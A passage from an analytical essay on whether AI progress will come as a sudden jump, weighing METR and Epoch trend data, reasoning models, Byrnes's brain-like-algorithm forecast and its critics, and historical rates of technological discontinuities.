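This affects estimates of when any acceleration began. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model, had one of about an hour in February 2025. Leading models crossed the easy stretch around the time that reasoning models arrived, so the tasks could account for part of the apparent speed-up in METR's data. They can't explain the rapid growth since then, because Fithian found that difficulty rises almost evenly above 30 minutes.

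The doubling time also changes little when the analysis allows for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), it moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. However, a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

### Reasoning models as a candidate for a jump

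OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. They kept the transformer design but relied much more on reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning. They are the most likely candidate for a jump in language models' abilities since GPT-4.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later results. On the first three measures, two separate lines did best, with a single step up when reasoning models arrived and growth two to three times faster afterwards. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the step is likely but not certain.

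Its size depends on the comparison. The estimates below use Epoch's scores, and all but those in the second and third rows also use the older line's unrounded slope of 6.4 points a year.

| Comparison | Gain in points | Earlier rate per year | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Epoch's two lines, September 2024 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| o1-mini against the previous record, using the rate since GPT-4 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
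| o1-mini against the previous record, using a longer history | 6.6 | 8 | 0.6 |
| o1 against the older line, December 2024 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 1.0 |

The second and third rows follow the AI Impacts method. The previous record was almost three months old. The longer history comes from Epoch AI, which extended the index back to December 2021 but warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

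The comparison between the two DeepSeek models is the most informative about architecture. DeepSeek built R1 by training the V3 base model further, so the two have the same design and pretraining. The extra training and longer answers produced a gain equal to about a year of progress. The gain was smaller for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which scored only 1 point more than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash from a month earlier.

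All these estimates are far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump. They roughly match the estimate that reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, which is about 1.6 years of growth. A year or two is still a lot in such a fast-moving field, but competitors had time to respond, and R1 overtook o1-preview on the index in a little over four months.

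The steeper slope has mattered more than the step. If the older line had continued, it would have reached about 144 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month, a level the older line would have taken almost three more years to reach. The initial step of 4.7 points accounts for only about a quarter of that lead of roughly 18 points.

It is less certain that reasoning models caused the change of slope. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because a fitted line that can change slope but cannot jump tends to start bending before a sudden step. But companies were also changing several things at once, including how much reinforcement learning they used and how much computation they spent on each answer.

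### Where the gains came from

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI scaling, has tried to separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of longer thinking. He compared models at the same answer length and found that reinforcement learning helped somewhat. But it also enabled models to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long, and most of the improvement came from those longer chains.

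Ord then compared the two kinds of scaling on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. In OpenAI's published charts, o1's score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent with 100 times as much computation for thinking, and from about 33 to 66 per cent with 100 times as much for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed about 10,000 times as much computation to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking.

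Reinforcement learning nevertheless improved models at little cost at first, because developers had used so little of it. By Ord's rough estimate, the first reasoning models cost only about 1 per cent more to train than ordinary ones. In October 2025 he estimated that developers had since increased this training about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Developers can scale up a new method this quickly for a few years when they start from almost nothing, which is a plausible reason for a jump in ability followed by faster improvement.

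The same reasoning implies that scaling up reinforcement learning will stop being cheap. Once it takes up most of the training budget, using ten times more of it raises the total cost nearly tenfold. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point. Yet the highest score on Epoch's index rose from 150 in October 2025 to 162 in June 2026, without any slowdown. He may still be right about reinforcement learning, since developers could have found the gains elsewhere or made the training more efficient. But the charts behind his estimates came mostly from one company and one kind of test.

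A company pays to train a model once, but it pays for the model's thinking with every use. If an ability requires 30 times as much thinking, each use of it costs 30 times as much. An ability can therefore appear suddenly in a test but spread slowly through the economy as prices fall.

### How general the acceleration is

WeirdML, the fourth of Epoch's measures, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and recent training has not targeted these conditions. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. But the three measures that showed one mostly cover mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

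METR found a similar division in its November 2026 update. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index.

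These results count against broad capability arriving suddenly, though they come from small sets of tasks that the testers chose. They don't show whether judgement is improving slowly or will stay low until models pass some threshold, as early MMLU scores did.

### A possible second acceleration

Progress may have sped up again since late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Scores on the AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark results, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI probably drove much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's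 estimate that capabilities were improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public data give a weaker signal. The highest score on Epoch's index rose by about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, and by about 18 points a year from then until June 2026. But the scores are uncertain enough that one straight line fits the whole period, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 is close to that line.

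If the acceleration is real and AI is driving it, the result could be an intelligence explosion, even if no single model is suddenly much more capable than the one before.

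## The forecast that an undiscovered brain-like algorithm will cause a jump

Steven Byrnes expects a jump to come from a different kind of AI than language models, so trends in language models would give no warning of it. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he predicted that researchers will eventually work out how the human cortex learns, or reinvent it, and that superintelligence will follow within about two years. He thinks a small group with a few computers could do it. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance instead expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence.

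### The argument and its numbers

Byrnes notes that people invented farming, computers and rockets with a brain design that has hardly changed since they lived on the African savannah. He credits a learning algorithm that he believes the whole cortex shares, and adds that even the whole brain's algorithm has to fit in the genome. Dozens of theories about the layers of the cortex contradict each other, and their simulations are toy models. A complete and correct theory would let a programmer build something that could see, speak and run a company, so he concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

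He thinks language models lack this algorithm and always will. For example, he thinks they cannot found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. In his view, their skill comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which quickly gives them a lot of knowledge but no clear way to go beyond what people already know.

A brain-like AI would learn from scratch, more as AlphaZero did. Bringing AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but taking it far beyond that level took little more. Byrnes likewise expects brain-like AI to seem irrelevant until its developers have solved nearly every problem, after which they can make it larger and faster and run a million copies. He doesn't think this requires the AI to redesign itself, though self-improvement could speed it up.

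| Claim | Byrnes's figure | What he offers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware needed to train human-level AI | About one gaming graphics card | An assertion, with a pointer to an earlier essay |
| Work needed to go from seemingly irrelevant to superhuman | 0–30 person-years | An argument |
| Time that this takes | 0–2 years | An argument that relies on the two figures above |
| Wait until the new kind of AI arrives | Probably 5–25 years | A guess, with a few historical comparisons |
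| Chance that language models get there | They never will | An assertion, which he later partly defended in an interview |

The figure of 0–30 person-years is the most surprising, since the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* assumes that language models need millions of person-years to cover the same distance. Byrnes reasons that progress would be slow only if some bottleneck kept the new AI below superhuman level through hundreds of person-years of work, yet still let it do impressive things, and he can't think of one. He also expects the 100,000 existing papers on the brain to supply any missing details once somebody understands the algorithm's outline. Failing to think of a bottleneck is weak evidence that none exists, especially for an algorithm nobody has discovered yet.

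### Computation and data in a human lifetime

Byrnes guesses that training a brain-like algorithm will take a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, which he considers a more realistic setup than one gaming card, together perform about 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would finish the training in 23 days at full speed, or about two months at the speeds developers usually achieve.

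A commenter on the post put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations, which is 15 times as much. Renting the hardware for that cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so this estimate implies that the brain does about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That rate follows if each of the cortex's 100 trillion synapses passes one signal a second and imitating a signal takes three operations. If imitating a signal took a thousand operations, a lifetime would need about 10²⁶, or five times as many as GPT-4's training used. Nobody knows how much of a neuron's chemistry a useful imitation has to include, so a gaming card might be enough, but that is far from established.

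The comparison of data is less speculative. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 50 years takes in about 365 million words. DeepSeek's larger V4 model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or roughly 25 trillion words, which is almost 70,000 times as much. The ratio is similar in driving. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 survey by Transformer, a news site about AI, mentions that its reporter passed her driving test after 50 hours of supervised practice. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation.

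People therefore learn some things from far fewer examples than current AI does. But someone learning to drive has already watched the world move for sixteen years, and also has innate guidance. Adam Marblestone told the publication Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters in human life, not at learning in general. Learning from few examples could also still take a lot of computation, because a system could perform an enormous number of operations on each one.

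### Why nobody has found it

AI companies have spent billions of dollars looking for better methods, so somebody would probably have noticed an algorithm this valuable. Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook very profitable breakthroughs for years, but he lists some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025. His example from science is causal inference, the study of how to work out causes from data, which stayed confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

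These examples show that ideas can be overlooked, but few of them resemble AI. The suitcase industry, unlike the AI industry, was not spending billions of dollars a year to improve its products. Causal inference is a closer comparison, but its framework did not bring anything like the sudden gain in ability that Byrnes expects.

Byrnes's other example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had proved it, despite a million-dollar prize. He imagined someone objecting that billions of dollars would have produced a proof, and replied "Maybe! But not necessarily." He gave the same reply to the suggestion that such a hard problem must have a complicated solution, because many proofs look elegant once found.

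Seventeen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, that the code compiles without errors, and that several independently written programs accept it.

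*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A few months earlier, in August, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but found a related result.

Byrnes's logical point still holds. The hypothesis was true and provable for 167 years before anyone proved it, and a simple learning algorithm could be just as hard to find. But he can no longer cite the hypothesis as a problem that resists heavy investment, because it was proved after companies spent billions on AI in general, though not on this problem.

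The proof is also inelegant so far. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points out that it has 17 million lines, probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages. Mathematicians may find a short proof later, because first proofs are often clumsy and there is little pressure on machines to write short ones. For now, the example slightly supports the view that a very hard problem would have a complicated answer.

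### Whether language models get there first

The proof matters more for two other objections. One is that language models will reach superintelligence before anyone finds a better algorithm. In the post, Byrnes replied that they won't, but declined to argue for it. He gave reasons in early 2026 in an interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*.

He argued that even reasoning models get most of their ability from imitation. He cited a paper in which the answer that a model gave on its first try after reinforcement learning usually turned up within a thousand tries by the model without that training. Picking one answer out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Pretraining supplies hundreds or thousands of bits, because a network with random weights would practically never produce the right answer. (Byrnes added that he wasn't sure how far to trust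 papers from outside the leading companies.)

Ten bits can still make a large difference on long tasks. If a task has three stages and the untrained model needs a thousand tries to get each one right, it needs about a billion tries to get all three right in a row. Training that makes each stage reliable makes this practically impossible task easy.

His other reason concerns memory. A language model keeps most of its knowledge in its weights, which stay fixed while people use it. Otherwise it can draw only on its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Byrnes accepts that a model might invent a major new mathematical concept, but doubts that it could spend months building further concepts on that one if all of them had to stay in the context window. People starting from very little invented language, science and a world economy. He does not expect that millions of language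 models, sealed in a data centre for thousands of years with no new data, would do anything comparable.

The Riemann proof is some evidence against this argument. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 separate modules of code. No context window holds all of that, but a model can save results in files and look up the ones it needs, so it can build on earlier work without changing its weights. It is less clear whether a model could develop a whole field of ideas this way, because one proof is a much narrower goal than founding a science, and Alpöge chose the direction.

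The other objection is that AI will discover the new algorithm itself, as part of ordinary progress. Byrnes answered in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models would help researchers only as search engines and programming libraries already do. That estimate looks too low, given that a model supplied a crucial idea in the best-known open problem in mathematics. Still, mathematical ideas are easier to test, because a proof checker can determine definitively whether a proof works. An early version of a brain-like algorithm might do worse than existing methods in every test, and neither a person nor a model could easily tell it from a bad idea.

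Byrnes also said he was not sure he cared who makes the discovery, because his subject is what happens afterwards. That is reasonable if his concern is how to make the new AI safe, but who makes the discovery matters for forecasting. If language models are good enough to discover the algorithm, AI would already be very capable before the jump, so the jump would be smaller by comparison.

### Weak and costly early versions

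In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made what is probably the most serious objection. New technologies usually work badly at first, so he expects the first brain-like systems to be inefficient and to need huge data centres. He also expects developers to combine them with language models, which would blend them into existing trends. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

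Greenblatt doubts that a simple core implies quick development. He says a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet developing them took many years of research. He also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimates from the training curves of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computation.

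Whether that range is large depends on where it starts. If the first human-level system takes 2 × 10²² operations, as Byrnes's guess implies, its developers could multiply that by 300 almost immediately, because the total would still be less than a third of what GPT-4 took. If the first such system already fills the largest data centres, a 300-fold increase would take about four years at the 4.1-fold yearly growth mentioned earlier, though better algorithms would shorten the wait. This part of the disagreement therefore depends mostly on how inefficient the first human-level version will be, and Byrnes doesn't defend his low figure in the post.

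Byrnes replied that a brain-like system becomes impressive only when it is almost complete, because until then language models will do everything better. He thinks attaching pieces of it to a language model would not help, because the valuable part is the cortex's algorithm and AI developers already know about the other parts, such as learning from reward. He adds that mixing in more imitation could even do harm. For example, a learner who doesn't understand what someone says asks what they mean, and a habit of repeating it instead would interfere with learning.

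Greenblatt answered that developers only need some way to use human data, regardless of how the brain uses it. Byrnes had compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new AI to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies a different future, in which language models first automate a substantial share of human work. In that future, a new method would then overtake the best people quickly, over a year or two, but with vast computing resources rather than in a basement.

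Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm should consist of many innovations that were each useful by themselves, because evolution keeps a change only if it helps straight away. If there are twenty, the first few might produce a crude general AI, and the rest might take years to find. This fits Marblestone's guess of 20 or 30 algorithms.

But researchers don't have to discover the parts in the order in which they evolved. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder ones that worked, but as a third commenter noted, someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. This "missing gears" situation, described earlier, could cause a jump, though it gives no reason to think that the work after the first impressive result would take only 30 person-years.

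### Whether a new paradigm would continue the old trend

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts, for the sake of argument, that AGI needs a new paradigm, meaning a basic approach as different from today's as the transformer was from what came before. But he argues that the new paradigm could arrive soon and would probably continue the existing trend.

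He estimates the date with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that says something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Suppose T years have passed since the last great advance, and the whole gap until the next one is L years. If today could equally well be any moment in that gap, the fraction T/L is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within t years only if that fraction is at least T/(T + t), so the chance is

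t / (T + t)

The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so the formula gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance within three years, 50 per cent within nine, and 75 per cent within 27. He dates deep learning to 2010, 16 years before he wrote, so the formula gives a 25 per cent chance of an advance as important as deep learning within a little more than five years.

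The rule contains no information about AI and would pass a test on any history, including AI's. In a gap of any length, the next advance is within T/3 years during exactly the last quarter of the gap, so if someone picks moments at random, the 25 per cent forecast will be correct a quarter of the time. The rule can also mislead for decades. Alexander dates multi-layer networks to 1967 and deep learning to 2010, a gap of 43 years. In 1979, the rule would have given a 25 per cent chance of the next advance by 1983.

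The answer also depends on which advances count. Alexander's list includes chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024, and if that is a paradigm, the 25 per cent point is eight months away. Assuming instead that advances arrive at random at a constant rate lowers the estimate. If the advances counted are neural networks in about 1957, multi-layer networks, deep learning and the transformer, the average gap is 20 years, and the chance of another advance within three years is 14 per cent.

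Alexander thinks the next advance will probably come sooner than Lindy's law suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI is starting to help them. That is a good reason to prefer his figure to 14 per cent. However, both figures give the chance of some major advance, which might not be the one required for AGI.

His argument about the trend doesn't depend on the date. In the past, new paradigms let progress continue after an old method stopped improving with more computation. Companies have little reason to risk money on a replacement while language models keep improving. If the models stop improving, Astral Codex Ten predicts a few months of confusion while companies try out ideas they already have, before progress resumes where it left off.

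The record partly supports him. By the estimates in earlier sections, the transformer brought a gain equal to about three years of growth in computation, and reasoning models a step of a year or two, so neither was a large jump. But after reasoning models arrived, progress ran two to three times faster than before. Byrnes can also say that these advances belong to the wrong category, because each improved the kind of AI that companies were already building. He told Liron that someone who invents a heat shield for a rocket has done nothing for aeroplanes, and that people could overlook progress towards a brain-like algorithm for the same reason.

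### The rival programmes of 2026

Several well-funded companies are now looking for alternatives to language models. Yann LeCun left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, saying that scaling language models would not lead to human-level AI. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than a billion dollars to build world models, which predict how a situation will change and how actions will affect it.

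LeCun's design has the acronym JEPA, for joint embedding predictive architecture. A video model that predicts every pixel wastes effort on details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. JEPA turns each part of a scene into a summary and predicts one summary from another. In simplified form, training reduces

‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

where x is the part of the scene the system can see, y is the hidden or future part, E is the network that makes summaries and P is the network that predicts. The system could cheat by giving everything the same summary, so designers have to add something that prevents this. A robot that used one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, could move objects on command that it had not seen before.

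David Silver, who led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero work, raised over a billion dollars in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence. He wants AI to learn everything from its own experience, without imitating people. Of these programmes, his is the closest to what Byrnes describes. AlphaZero had exact rules and a final score to learn from, but most of life has neither, so Silver's programme also has to find a way to learn without them.

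Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs takes a third approach, combining language models with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. He compares a language model to a net that always has some small holes, however densely people weave it. His company says its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's journalists, who are not engineers, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same task and thought the similar design it produced looked passable.

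Some leading researchers who remain in the mainstream also think that ideas are missing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, to study new architectures.

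None of the new companies has yet produced a system that competes with language models in general use. The head of Odyssey, which also builds world models, compares current world models to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. If one of these programmes succeeds, the result will probably look more like Greenblatt's picture than Byrnes's, because the companies have large budgets, investors who read about their progress, and a reason to show off early versions. Until recently, one could explain why nobody had found the algorithm by pointing out that most of the money went to language models. That explanation becomes less convincing with each year that the alternatives have billions of dollars and do not overtake language models.

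### Predictions that language models would stall

In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, published detailed predictions in *A Bear Case*. He expected language models to become useful tools but never lead to AGI, though he said he was not fully committed to this view.

| Prediction | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 bring only subtle improvements | Wrong |
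| Reinforcement learning helps little where answers are hard to check | Partly right so far |
| Models remain terrible at long tasks | Wrong for tasks with clear instructions |
| AI probably beats FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2025 | Too optimistic, since the best models still failed most of them |
| Longer reasoning does not lead to AI "solving" mathematics | Increasingly doubtful |
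| Reports of AI making discoveries prove misleading | Wrong in at least one major case |
| Someone finds a different approach, probably in the 2030s | Still open |

Ruthenis had allowed for "meaningless benchmark jumps", so higher scores alone would not refute him. GPT-6 Astra's lead of 16 points over GPT-5 on Epoch's index is one such jump. The proteins that bound their targets in a laboratory and the Riemann proof are better evidence against him, because a model could not have produced either just by being good at tests. He also expected AI companies to get GPT-6 by scaling up pretraining, but much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. He had expected little from those methods outside a few fixed tasks.

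Ruthenis's prediction about hard-to-check work has held up best, since the clearest acceleration has been in mathematics and programming, where results are easier to check. He wrote that if AI solved mathematics, his other predictions might fail as well. AI has not solved all of mathematics, but it is much closer than he expected.

Byrnes made fewer predictions with dates, so his forecasts are harder to check. He told Liron that he used to say language models would plateau, but no longer thinks "plateau" was the right word. He gave the example of chess programs, which keep getting better at chess though nobody expects them to do anything else. He also conceded he would probably have been surprised by how much language models can now do, although he had never held a strong view about it. He still expects that they will never match the brain in some respects, and that the next kind of AI will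 go from obscurity to superintelligence in a year or two, or less.

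## Which observations would tell the views apart

An obvious starting point for estimating the chance of a sudden jump in AI is how often other technologies have jumped. New evidence about AI can raise or lower that estimate only if the evidence was more likely under some of the three views than under others.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, covers 38 measures of progress in 21 areas. The researchers looked for inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, and offered a bounty for suggestions. They then collected historical data and searched it for advances equal to at least a century of earlier progress. They also judged whether each advance clearly broke with the trend, since a departure from a patchy or erratic record means little. Ten events passed both tests.

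| Event | What rose | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
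| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one such jump. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so this share is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. Many of the trends cover centuries, and the average was about one large, clear jump per thousand years of a trend.

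In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He read about each one and judged whether it had ever jumped. He thought 19 had and another 13 might have, and he called the jump big for 12 technologies (24 per cent of the list). The big jump came after an average of 88 years in those 12, counting from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. That suggests about a 1 per cent chance of a big jump each year, for a technology that has one at all.

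Sempere's sample is fairer, but his measurements are looser, because he relied on his own judgement where AI Impacts used data. He guessed that a third of his big jumps would meet AI Impacts' standard, which implies that 8 per cent of technologies had such a jump. He raised this to 30 per cent for AI, but admitted that he had no principled method for the adjustment. Both counts cover a technology's whole history, so the chance of a jump just before broad human-level AI should be lower, unless there is a special reason to expect one then.

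### What the jumps had in common

Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that four of the ten events concern speed across the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, the average speed that the fastest liners reached in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes lacked the range until 1919, when they were already four times as fast as ships, so sixteen years of steady improvement appeared in the record all at once.

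Jumps were also much more common in single features than in overall performance. In 16 trends about product features, such as the size of ships, AI Impacts found 73 jumps equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. It found only two, neither large, in six trends that roughly measured how well a product did its main job. The Great Eastern, for example, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship but lost money for years. This is some reason to expect fewer jumps in broad capability than in scores on particular tests.

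The study gives little support to the idea that simple inventions cause more jumps, which the "one algorithm" argument depends on. Grace lists as an open question whether jumps come more often from insights, or in technologies with fewer parts. The trends closest to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps. Penicillin produced no jump in the trend for syphilis deaths. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a fairly simple machine, produced at most a moderate jump, and the record is unreliable. Nuclear weapons depended on a new physical insight, but turning it into a bomb cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

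Jumps tend to accompany changes in the rate of progress, which is a more useful pattern for forecasting. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Reasoning models had a similar effect on a much smaller scale, with a modest step followed by a steeper trend.

The record of AI progress contains few large jumps. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when neural networks took the lead in 2012, though the image-recognition trend was only two years old by then. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning tests up to late 2021. They estimated that at most about one improvement in fifty is ten times the size of recent ones. If a test gets two new records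 a year, an improvement of that size is a jump of about four and a half years, less than half the ten years that AI Impacts counts as substantial.

Competition may also make steps smaller. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) followed 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers and batteries. Performance typically stayed flat and then stepped up. By their estimates, almost 20 years passed between gains of about 12 per cent in incandescent bulbs, while optical fibre improved about ninefold every two years. When more technologies competed in a market, the steps were smaller but further apart. This partly supports Christiano's expectation that there are fewer surprises in a field with many competitors. But Sood and colleagues counted rival technologies, not rival companies, and today's AI companies mostly compete with versions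 of one technology.

### Observations that separate the views

Historical rates apply equally to all three views of AI. The observations in the next table fit some views better than others.

| Observation | View that predicts it | How well it separates the views |
|---|---|---|
| A model succeeds in a new domain without training aimed at it | Scaling | Fairly well, if the domain is really new |
| A system trained with very little computation matches the leading models | Missing-algorithm | Very well, if it did not learn from a larger model |
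| Gains vanish when engineers remove domain-specific parts | Many-parts | Fairly well, if extra computation does not restore them |
| Area-specific cortical circuits persist when scientists swap the inputs | Many-parts | Fairly well for the brain, weakly for AI |
| The trend in combined capability changes for good | Scaling if spending rose, missing-algorithm if it did not | Weakly, until the cause is known |
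| Capability stalls although computation keeps growing | Missing-algorithm and many-parts | Well against scaling, poorly between the other two |

Language models have read about almost everything, so it is hard to find a domain that is new to them. One option is a newly invented game with unfamiliar rules. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models get better at a task by attempting it. The first results, in July, suggested that they struggle to improve this way. Byrnes would expect this, since he thinks language models lack the brain's way of learning. Someone who thinks broad capability requires many parts could equally say that learning from experience is one of the parts still missing, and someone who believes in scaling could say that a larger model might succeed. A clear success would be more informative than this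 failure, because neither Byrnes's view nor the many-parts view gives much reason to expect one.

The low-computation test needs a strict threshold. Training methods become more efficient every year, so matching the leading systems with a third of their computation would be unremarkable, while matching them with a thousandth would be hard to explain without a new algorithm. Developers would also have to show that the system had not been trained on a larger model's answers, since it would then benefit from the computation used to train that model.

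Removing specialised parts can mislead in the other direction. Without its chess-specific part, the efficient chess transformer described earlier would play worse, but thirty times the computation might make up the loss. Researchers therefore need to run the experiment at several scales. If the gap between the general and the specialised system closes as both grow, the part saved computation but wasn't necessary, as the scaling view implies, whereas a gap that stays the same or widens would support the many-parts view.

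The brain experiment would extend the work on rewired ferrets by sending visual signals to an area of frontal cortex from birth. If the area's local circuits still developed in their usual form and followed their own learning rule, that would be strong evidence against a single cortical algorithm. It would also weaken the main argument for the missing-algorithm view, although an engineer might still find a simple general algorithm that no brain uses. The opposite result would show that frontal cortex is flexible, but not that its algorithm is simple enough for anyone to find soon.

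### An example with invented numbers

Probabilities make it easier to see how much an observation should change a forecast. The figures below are invented. Suppose someone gives the three views probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and thinks a jump on the way to broad human-level AI is far more likely if the missing-algorithm view is right.

| View | Probability at the start | Chance of a jump if the view is right | Chance of a smooth year if the view is right | Probability after a smooth year |
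|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| Missing-algorithm | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| Many-parts | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The overall chance of a jump at the start is

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.134

or about 13 per cent. Three quarters of it comes from the missing-algorithm view, although that view has the lowest probability.

Then a year passes in which capability rises smoothly at its usual rate. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each view's starting probability by the chance of this observation under that view, then divide each product by the total so that the results add up to one. The products are 0.45, 0.14 and 0.15, and their total is 0.74. With the new probabilities, the chance of a jump falls from 13.4 to 13.1 per cent.

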